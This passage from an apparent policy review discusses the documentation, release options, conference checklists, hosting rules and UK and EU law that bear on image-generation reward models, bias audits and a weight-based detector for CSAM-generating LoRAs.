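| Images | Released, then withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes, except those borrowed from two older datasets | Relies on Pick-a-Pic v1 |
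| Rater instructions | One line in the web application | Full document | Criteria for ranking | Short summary | None on the card |
| Licence for weights | None shown | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | None shown |
| Stated limits | None on the card | In the paper | None on its first model page | None on the card | On the card |
| Safety tests | None on the card | Example pictures in the paper | None on its first model page | None on the card | None on the card |

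Published vote counts can still be hard to interpret. An example record on the HPSv3 card has a vote of 12 to 7 and a confidence of 0.9999907. The confidence depends on the raters' estimated ability, not on the vote, so a user who reads only that number could think the raters almost all agreed. The choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney have no vote counts because Ma and colleagues collected them from Discord.

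Reward models that have appeared since HPSv3 include its successor, *HPSv3++* (2026). *RationalRewards* (2026) describes another, with 8 billion parameters, that reasons about images and predicts human choices better than all the open models that only output a score. A reward model that predicts human choices better can still be unsafe to optimise. If most raters favour attractive faces, for example, learning this bias makes the model more accurate.

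### Proposed norms and current practice

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended and unsuitable uses, its training data, and how well it works for different groups of people.

The cards for the main reward models fall well short of this. Hugging Face's *Model Card for PickScore v1* recommends the model as "a general scoring function", gives its training procedure as "TODO - add paper", and ends with a template placeholder for missing information. Hugging Face's *HPSv2* shows that the first README for HPS v2 was only 28 bytes long, about enough to name the licence. The HPSv3 card gives detailed instructions for using and training the model but doesn't state the model's limits. It names the base network as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the top, but the training settings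 list Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which matches the paper.

The SD3.5 card is the only one of the five with a clear statement of intended use. It recommends the model for research and for ranking images, and warns against treating it as a safety classifier or a universal judge of human preference. It also warns in general terms that the model may have inherited biases from Pick-a-Pic, but doesn't mention the CSAM in that dataset.

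Otani and colleagues' standard form for reporting raters' qualifications, pay and agreement was designed for evaluation, but the same information would help people judge a reward model. ImageReward comes closest to this standard. Xu and colleagues published their full instructions and reported that 95.8% of their raters had at least a college-level education and that agreement between raters was 65.3%. Little is known about PickScore's raters, whose main instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer".

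*Attractive Faces* goes further and suggests changing how researchers collect labels, by testing different wordings, asking for separate ratings of different qualities, and encouraging raters to spend longer on each image. Slower participants showed less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant, so the evidence for encouraging raters to take longer is weak.

Abdel Magid and colleagues call for better data collection, training and optimisation methods. Developers could also use their audit as a practical test of new reward models, by optimising a few hundred ordinary pictures of people and counting how many become sexualised or change in apparent race or gender. None of the five releases includes results from such a test. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't replace it, because gradient-based optimisation leads to images far outside the range that raters saw.

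Some biases can be reduced after training. *Attractive Faces* adjusted each score according to the attractiveness of the face. This lowered the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The correction needs a second network to estimate attractiveness, and that network reflects the taste of its own raters. An optimiser might also still exploit the weak correlation that remains.

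Xu and colleagues suggest training several reward models and limiting the use of any one, because no single model represents everyone's taste. Using several models would help only where their biases differ. Using HPS v2 instead of PickScore should reduce sexualised images, but adding ImageReward to HPS v2 would do little to reduce racial bias, since both favour White subjects.

Another proposal is a licence that forbids particular uses. The Responsible AI Licenses initiative promotes such licences, and the first versions of Stable Diffusion came with one. None of the five reward models lists such a licence. Three use Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, and the other two list no licence, which leaves it unclear what others may do with them.

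A restriction on use would not have prevented the harms the audit found, because those came from using reward models as intended, to improve ordinary pictures. Such a restriction might deter a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but it would have little effect on an anonymous user. For most reward models, a clear permissive licence and a thorough model card would probably do more good.

### Different norms for different models

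The best way to document and release a scoring model depends on its purpose. The table compares PickScore with the watermark scorer from Yoon and colleagues' experiment and the classifier Abdel Magid and colleagues used.

| | General preference model | Narrow scorer | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PickScore | Watermarks on churches | Freepik's NSFW classifier |
| Training labels | 583,747 comparisons | 30 malign and about 150 benign images | 100,000 images with synthetic labels |
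| Meaning of the output | How likely people are to choose the image over another | Whether the image has one specific fault | How explicit the image is |
| Suitable images | Almost any, with a prompt | Output from one generator on one subject | Almost any |
| Effort to replace | Months of work and many raters | Minutes of labelling | A large new set of explicit and ordinary images |

The strongest argument for openly releasing general preference models is that outsiders can find faults the developers missed. If PickScore had been available only through a website that returned scores, Abdel Magid and colleagues could have compared its rankings of different groups, but they could not have computed the gradients that showed how strongly it sexualised women. Open weights also let different teams measure their results with the same tool.

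The main argument against release is that a popular reward model passes its faults on to the new generators developers train with it. People who use those generators may never learn which reward model shaped them, and withdrawing it later would not correct the generators. But withholding one reward model would not remove the bias from the others, and it would make the problem harder to study. It is usually better to release the weights, but only after testing what happens when someone optimises the score, and to publish the results on the model card. Teams that can't share the data should also explain what it contained and why they withheld it.

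Safety classifiers need different tests. Other researchers use them as measuring instruments, so their errors can distort many studies. A developer should report how often the classifier wrongly flags or misses images of different groups, and explain where the boundaries between categories lie. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that Freepik's classifier performed better than other public ones, especially on generated images. That makes it useful, but high overall accuracy could still hide different error rates for images of men and women.

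Publishing such a classifier lets people check in advance whether an image will get past it, so a company that relies on one classifier to protect its service has a reason to keep that version private. For research and for small services that can't build their own, the benefits of a public classifier will usually outweigh this risk. The exception is a classifier trained on illegal images, because people could use it to steer a generator toward making such images.

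Narrow scorers built from a few dozen labels need less documentation but more of the original data. A general model card would be little help in judging whether a watermark scorer works. Another team needs to know the definition of a watermark, the version of the base model, the guidance weight and whether training used noisy images. It also needs the labelled images, if they are safe to share, because a scorer trained on a small set can learn an accidental pattern. For instance, if most of the 30 images of watermarked churches happened to have blue skies, using the scorer might reduce blue skies along with watermarks. Anyone could notice this pattern in the images, but it would be hard to find in the weights.

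A large audit of race and gender would make sense for Yoon and colleagues' stray-text task, where the prompt asks for a photo of a human, but not for pictures of churches. If the images with lettering showed more men than women, removing them could change the mix of men and women in the rest. A team would need about 390 images with guidance and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 50% to 40%. Yoon and colleagues judged 2,500 images for each reported result, so a team that had already generated that many could run this check on the same images.

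## Partial release, and what conferences, hosting sites and laws require

A team can choose a different level of access for each file in a release. It might publish the watermark labels from the church task immediately, share the Stable Diffusion images of undressed bodies only with people who identify themselves, and let one reviewer inspect anything too sensitive to release. Conference rules, hosting sites and criminal law limit these choices.

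### How researchers have described the options

In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that treating release as a yes-or-no question was polarising the debate. They split it into decisions about what to release, when, and to whom. A team can release anything from a finished program to a paper with few details. It can publish immediately, on a fixed date, after regular reviews of the risk, after an event such as another group's replication, or in stages of increasing power. It can share the work with the public, people approved one at a time, organisations that have passed an audit, or a trusted group with a shared repository.

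*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks access to a generative AI system on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The scale suits a company with one large model, but an alignment experiment is harder to place on it because its code may be fully open while some of its images stay closed.

### Five forms of partial release

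| Form | Who gets what | What others can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Everyone gets the files, but later | Everything, once the delay ends | The base model may disappear before then |
| Gated download | Approved people get the files | Approved people can reproduce the whole experiment | Any of them can pass the files on |
| Queries through an interface | Users get scores or images, but not the weights | How the model treats new inputs | Access ends when the owner closes the server |
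| Private review | A few reviewers get the files, and the public gets their verdict | Reviewers can reproduce the result | Outsiders can't find what the reviewers missed |
| Harmless substitute | Everyone gets the method and safe data | Whether the method works on the safe data | The result may not hold for the sensitive data |

A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, for example to add a filter to a hosting site. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that some people think it futile to hold back anything that others can easily develop, while others think even a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. For a small classifier with guidance, the first view is more convincing, since an AI agent could probably rebuild the method within days. A delay can also hinder reproduction, because the files may be hard to use if the base model goes offline in the meantime, as Runway's copy of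 Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

Gated access depends on every approved person keeping the files private. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Checking applicants is also difficult. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers looking people up on Google to judge whether they might have harmful aims. Gating is therefore a weak safeguard for a file that could do serious damage after a single leak. It suits files whose harm grows with the number of people who hold them, such as detailed records of raters' choices.

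An interface keeps the weights on the owner's server. Users can send images to a reward model and use the scores it returns to test its accuracy or repeat a filtering experiment. They can't repeat guidance, which needs the gradient at every step, unless the owner also runs the sampler for them. The scores can also serve as labels, so a few hundred of them may be enough for someone to train a similar model. Limiting queries would slow this copying, but also honest checks. At 1,000 images a day, scoring the 5,400 images in the crossed design described earlier would take six days. The owner must also state which version of the model is running, or two teams could get different scores without knowing why.

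Researchers can sometimes replace sensitive data with something harmless. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect LoRA add-on files made to generate CSAM, but avoided training or testing on such files. Instead, they trained LoRAs on synthetic faces of different apparent ages and tested whether a program could tell the ages apart. They also withheld where they had found suspicious LoRAs online and the details of two moderately effective ways to evade the detector.

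Another team can repeat the age experiment, but it doesn't show how well the detector would find the real target. Alignment teams that use a substitute have the same problem. Removing watermarks from images of churches shows that a method works on watermarks, but it may work less well on nudity, which may be rarer, more varied or harder to define. The best substitute is a harmless feature that is about as common as the sensitive one and about as hard to recognise.

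### A proposal with three tiers

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the strength of a claim be linked to the access its authors allow. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a company may report that its model falls below a danger threshold but withhold the questions, the scoring rules and the reasons for choosing that threshold.

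| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk to safety, privacy or legal compliance | Code, data or substitutes, scoring rules, exact model version and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | The files to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redactions to everyone | A strong but qualified conclusion |
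| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

The restricted tier is the most original part. Authors could still describe their findings but couldn't use them to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. A paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper at NeurIPS.

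Authors would also list every safety claim in an inventory, stating which version of the system they tested, in what setting, with which components, and how uncertain the claim is. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its existing checklist. In the second, it would test a confidential panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would spend 40 to 60 hours in total on each paper. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how openly others could check them, and NeurIPS could reject papers whose authors claimed confidentiality in bad faith.

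### Applying the tiers to a small image experiment

The proposal targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the paper tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took far less computation. The paper's claims must also be about whether a model is safe enough, not just about a measurement. Yoon and colleagues' finding that 1.36% of bedrooms are still broken is a measurement, so their paper would be outside the scope on both counts.

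Smaller models could also be covered, because Vishwarupe and colleagues make an exception for any claim that justifies releasing a model for broad use, whatever its size. If a company added a nudity scorer to a public generator and concluded that the generator was now safe to launch, its paper might fall within the rules. An academic paper that reported the same percentages without that conclusion probably would not.

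A team outside the scope could still use the tiers voluntarily. Yoon and colleagues' generated church images and labels would fit the public tier. The 30 screenshots from Shutterstock's website might not, because publishing them could infringe copyright. Most of the images from the stray-text task could be public, but those showing undressed people would be available only to a reviewer. If a team blurred the bodies instead, it would have to check how this affected training, since the reward model learned from the original images. If an authorised organisation trained a scorer on CSAM, most of the evidence would be in the restricted tier, and the organisation could report using the scorer but not claim that the scorer made a generator safe.

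The full panel would be out of proportion here, because forty hours is 800 times as long as the three minutes of labelling in the paper's title. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also allow a single qualified reviewer to check confidential material that doesn't concern the gravest dangers. That reviewer could, for example, recount the evaluation images for the church task.

The inventory and scope statement would be more useful to a small team than the tiers. For the church result, a scope statement would name the base model, the five reward models and the use of recurrence. It would state that the researchers judged their own output and didn't measure agreement between raters. It would also report an interval, to answer the fifth question on the proposed checklist. All this would fit in a paragraph and wouldn't require releasing any sensitive files.

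### Objections to the proposal

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a reproducibility rule can be responsible even though some safety tests are too dangerous to publish. They point out that two of their tiers require no public release, and that medical ethics boards and computer-security teams already review secret material. Their argument holds where suitable reviewers exist, but it doesn't help much with CSAM, because who may look at it depends on the law, not on a conference.

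Companies could also avoid the rule by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues predict that most would still want the credibility of peer review, but they don't measure how many would leave. They also think that a company unwilling to show its evidence even in confidence has revealed something about its claim.

A laboratory test may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, even if others can reproduce the test exactly. The scope statement is meant to make this limitation clear, but it can't remove it, because an image generator's users will always write prompts that no evaluation included.

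Confidential reviewers might be too close to the companies they review, or might leak what they see. The proposal includes three-year terms, access logs, and a ban on panel members reviewing anyone they have worked with in the past five years. It is inconsistent about who could serve. The main text limits the panel to independent academics and staff of government AI institutes, but an appendix also admits people from private evaluation organisations and lets industry researchers advise without a vote.

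A more serious weakness of confidential review is that it happens only once. A panel using a checklist in 2023 could easily have approved both Pick-a-Pic and PickScore, whose worst faults were discovered only when outsiders examined the public files.

### The NeurIPS main track

NeurIPS has not adopted the tiers, and its 2026 checklist includes none of the proposed questions. Every paper must include the checklist, or NeurIPS rejects it without review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question, and the answers appear with the published paper. A "no" is acceptable if the authors give a good reason, such as error bars requiring too much compute.

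The NeurIPS checklist encourages authors to release code but does not require it. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution. NeurIPS also accepts that code is proprietary as a reason not to release it. Authors must still provide some reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify the result. A detailed description may be enough for a new algorithm, but for a new model, authors need to give others access to it or a way to rebuild it.

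Several questions apply directly to small-feedback experiments. Authors who report error bars should explain which sources of variation they include, such as starting weights or the choice of training data. Following this guidance would have made clear what changed between the five trials in the worked case. Authors who use human raters should provide the full instructions, screenshots where relevant, and details of pay. They should also describe any risks to the raters and, if their institution or country requires ethics approval, state whether they obtained it.

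In its checklist, NeurIPS asks about safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restricted access, for models with a high risk of misuse. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers don't need them. It also asks authors who release images from the internet to explain how they avoided unsafe ones. A watermark scorer would need no safeguards under this question, but a generator tuned towards explicit images probably would.

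Authors have less freedom over how they run a study than over what they report. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook requires at least the local minimum wage for crowd workers and contractors. A team may have a good reason not to publish its pay rates, but it must still pay that minimum. Researchers must also follow their institution's rules on human participants or, where no formal process exists, can arrange an informal review. Authors who label their own images may not need approval, but a team that recruits people to rate explicit images should expect to need it.

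Under the code, authors should also confirm that a dataset is still available and stop using it if its creators have taken it down, except to audit or criticise it. A new NeurIPS paper could therefore audit a saved copy of Pick-a-Pic v1 but should not train a generator on it unless its creators have made it available again. The MIT licence may allow both uses, but that doesn't settle whether a conference will accept the work.

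Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, and NeurIPS can investigate even after publication. Penalties include withdrawing the paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions.

Authors can also submit code and data privately for review, in a file of up to 100 MB. That limit is far too small for Pick-a-Pic, but 600 compressed images of 100 KB each would take up 60 MB. A team with a small feedback dataset can therefore show reviewers every labelled image, as long as the images are legal to share, before deciding what to make public.

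### The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets

NeurIPS has a track with stricter rules for papers whose main contribution is an evaluation or a dataset. The track's call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires code at submission if the main contribution is a program for others to reuse, such as a benchmark or a data generator. Other papers may omit the code. Under the reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026), they must then explain why, and reviewers judge whether the paper gives enough detail to assess its claims without the code.

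In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) requires new datasets to be accessible to reviewers at submission, without a personal request to the researchers, and public by the deadline for the final version. It may remove a paper from the proceedings if the authors don't publish the data. Papers were due on 6 May 2026 and decisions came on 24 September, so authors could keep their data from the public for more than four months by giving reviewers a private link.

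The choice of track can therefore determine whether a team has to publish its labels. A paper that presents a new way to remove unwanted images could go to the main track, where releasing the labels is optional. If the same team presented the labels as a new preference dataset, it would have to make them public.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) allows gating only if it serves the public good, for example by protecting medical data. The approval process must also be open to a large section of the public, respond quickly and last for many years. Authors who use gating for other reasons risk rejection. Most small teams couldn't promise to answer requests for years, so they would probably need an established service to do it.

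The guidance gives reasons both for and against gating. A NeurIPS metadata tool for authors in this track lists gated release as a way to reduce a dataset's risks. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines give a child-safety dataset that seems to lack suitable gating as an example of a reason to request an ethics review. Reviewers could therefore object to some datasets for being gated and to others for being open. The two positions are compatible if authors gate only datasets that pose real hazards, but authors have to argue that the hazard is real.

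Authors must also supply a machine-readable description of the data that covers known limitations and biases, sensitive information, suitable uses, social effects, and whether any data are synthetic. NeurIPS asks authors how they collected and labelled the data, including the instructions to raters and the raters' rate of agreement where available. For synthetic data, authors should document the prompts or seeds, or the generator they used.

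For studies centred on people, reviewers must check for ethics approval or an equivalent document, and for confirmation that all participants received fair pay. In the main track, by contrast, answering "no" to a question about reporting is normally acceptable if a reason is given.

### ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for language technology conferences, including some work that combines text and images. It also accepts "no" with a justification on the checklist in its submission form, but it rejects papers before review if authors repeatedly give neither a reason nor the section where the information appears.

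The questions about raters go further than those at NeurIPS. They cover instructions, warnings about offensive content, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics approval, and the raters' basic demographic and geographic characteristics. If an experiment has only three raters, giving each one's age, gender and country could identify them, so a team might protect their privacy by describing the group as a whole and explaining why.

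Authors should also describe how they checked their data for offensive content and personal information, and say whether they used other people's files for their intended purpose. For example, someone who obtained a dataset for research only should not use it to train a reward model for a commercial product.

| | NeurIPS main track | NeurIPS evaluations and datasets | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
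| Code | Optional, with some route to reproduction | Compulsory for reusable programs; otherwise optional with a reason | Optional with a reason |
| New data | Encouraged | Compulsory, and public by the final version | Optional with a reason |
| Gating | Possible safeguard for risky models | Exceptional for data | Possible way to reduce risk |
| Rater instructions and pay | Reported, or a reason given | As in the main track, with proof of approval and confirmation of fair pay for studies of people | Reported, or a reason given; also recruitment, consent and demographics |

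### How well authors comply

There is little direct evidence on whether authors answer these checklists accurately. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a language model that checked 234 papers, volunteered by their authors, against the NeurIPS 2024 checklist. The test can't provide a compliance rate for the whole conference, because it examined whether the tool was useful and because authors who volunteer may be more careful than most.

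NeurIPS ran automated checks on datasets in 2026 and rejected papers that clearly lacked the required description. It told reviewers that the checks might have missed some cases. A program can confirm that a link works and that a field contains text, but not that the stated biases are the important ones.

The surveys described earlier give indirect evidence about compliance. Many papers came without code, but that doesn't mean their authors broke the rules, since the rules let them decline to release it. Answering "yes" on the checklist and linking to an empty repository would be a breach, but nobody has matched the thousands of failed or empty links from those surveys to the authors' checklist answers.

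Such a study is becoming easier because more answers are public. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that accepted papers would appear with their checklist answers from that conference onwards. Misleading answers could already lead to rejection during review, and readers can now also compare the answers with the files.

### What hosting sites control

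Hosting sites limit what kinds of partial release are possible in practice. NeurIPS recommends four sites for datasets: Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML. It notes that Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle provide private links for reviewers. On Hugging Face, the owner of a gated repository can approve requests automatically or individually and receives each applicant's username and email address. Automatic approval records who took the files but barely restricts access. Individual approval offers more protection, provided someone keeps answering the requests.

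Sites can also remove files, as Civitai did when it banned models of real people. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 introduces a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply. A research team that publishes pictures of real people therefore needs a contact address that someone monitors.

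Finding harmful models is harder than finding harmful pictures. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 LoRAs for image generators on a large hosting site and found that only 21% contained a detailed record of their training. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also change a file's description. A site can't safely test a suspected CSAM model by generating images with it.

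Their detector reads the weights instead. A LoRA adds a matrix, ΔW, to some of the generator's existing weight matrices. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

where a is the pattern in the input that activates the change, w is the direction in which the LoRA pushes the generator's internal signal, and γ is the strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction w (up to its sign) from ΔW without running the generator. Making the LoRA weaker or changing its trigger word affects γ or a but should leave w much the same. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program combines the directions from 16 layers into a list of 12,480 numbers and gives them to a simple classifier.

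Africa and colleagues tested this on 300 LoRAs trained on faces of adults, youths or children. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, so chance is 0.5. The average over the three age groups was 0.993. When they hid the age behind a trigger word in another set of 60 LoRAs, the average fell to 0.83, although the score for children was still 0.96. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which is the right baseline for guessing one of three categories but not for AUROC. Compared with 0.5, the score of 0.68 for youths is only moderately better than chance.

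The detector also made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in a collection the size of the one they surveyed. The detector identifies age rather than abuse, so a LoRA trained on a family's ordinary photographs of a child could trigger it. Someone would have to investigate each alarm. Africa and colleagues recommend the method as one layer among several.

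Noise, rescaling and lower numerical precision hardly affected the detector, which scored at least 0.971 in every published test. But the two evasion methods that the researchers kept secret worked moderately well, so the published figures overstate the detector's robustness. Withholding the details is reasonable, but reporting how far each method lowered the score would have been more informative without revealing how the methods work.

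This kind of screening doesn't cover reward models, which are not LoRAs and don't produce images. A hosting site still has to rely on a reward model's documentation, or test the model on safe pictures, to judge what it does.

### The UK offence for image generators

Owning or sharing CSAM was already a crime in Britain. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) also makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" it. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, which is broad enough to include code and model weights. The offence covers tools for making realistic fakes as well as photographs, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to Osborne Clarke, it applies to individuals as well as companies, and the Act includes a separate offence for generators of intimate images.

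The offence was not yet in force by the summer. The Act became law on 29 April, and only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In July, the official text still marked Section 72 as "prospective". According to the government's notes to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), this means the provision has either never come into force or awaits changes that have no start date. A later order can bring it into force, so researchers should check its current status.

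Whether the offence covers a tool depends on what someone made or adapted it for. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the target as AI models optimised to create CSAM. A watermark scorer is clearly outside the offence. A general nudity classifier probably is too, because its developers made it to recognise images, even though others could misuse it. Someone who adapted that classifier to steer a generator towards CSAM, or fine-tuned a generator for that purpose, could commit the offence.

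A reward model trained on CSAM is the hardest case. Developers who built one to block such images could argue that they didn't make it to create them. The Act also has a defence for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it. No court has yet decided how the Act applies to a reward model.

The government plans a separate route for safety testing. Ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test whether models can produce CSAM, according to the official announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Hanson (2025) extended the plan to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Ministers have to set out the details in regulations. A university team gains no protection just because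 it is doing research, so it should not attempt such tests without authorisation.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added it to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through the Digital Omnibus amendment.

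The AI Act's prohibitions generally apply to AI systems that someone puts on the market, puts into service or uses. According to the Act's introduction, a model is not a system by itself and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. On that reading, the ban does not cover a reward model that only outputs a score, or guidance code with no generator attached. The same reading would not exempt an application that combined them with a generator to undress people.

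The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory study of how to prevent nudification should therefore be legal under the Act, though not necessarily under national criminal law. The exemption would be much harder to claim for a working nudification demo on a public website, even one run by a university. An open-source licence wouldn't help, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

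For most alignment teams, releasing the images carries more legal risk than releasing the code or the reward model. A team can restrict access to a dataset of adult nudity and give it a restrictive licence, but these steps don't make it lawful to share CSAM, because sending an illegal image to even one approved colleague is distribution.
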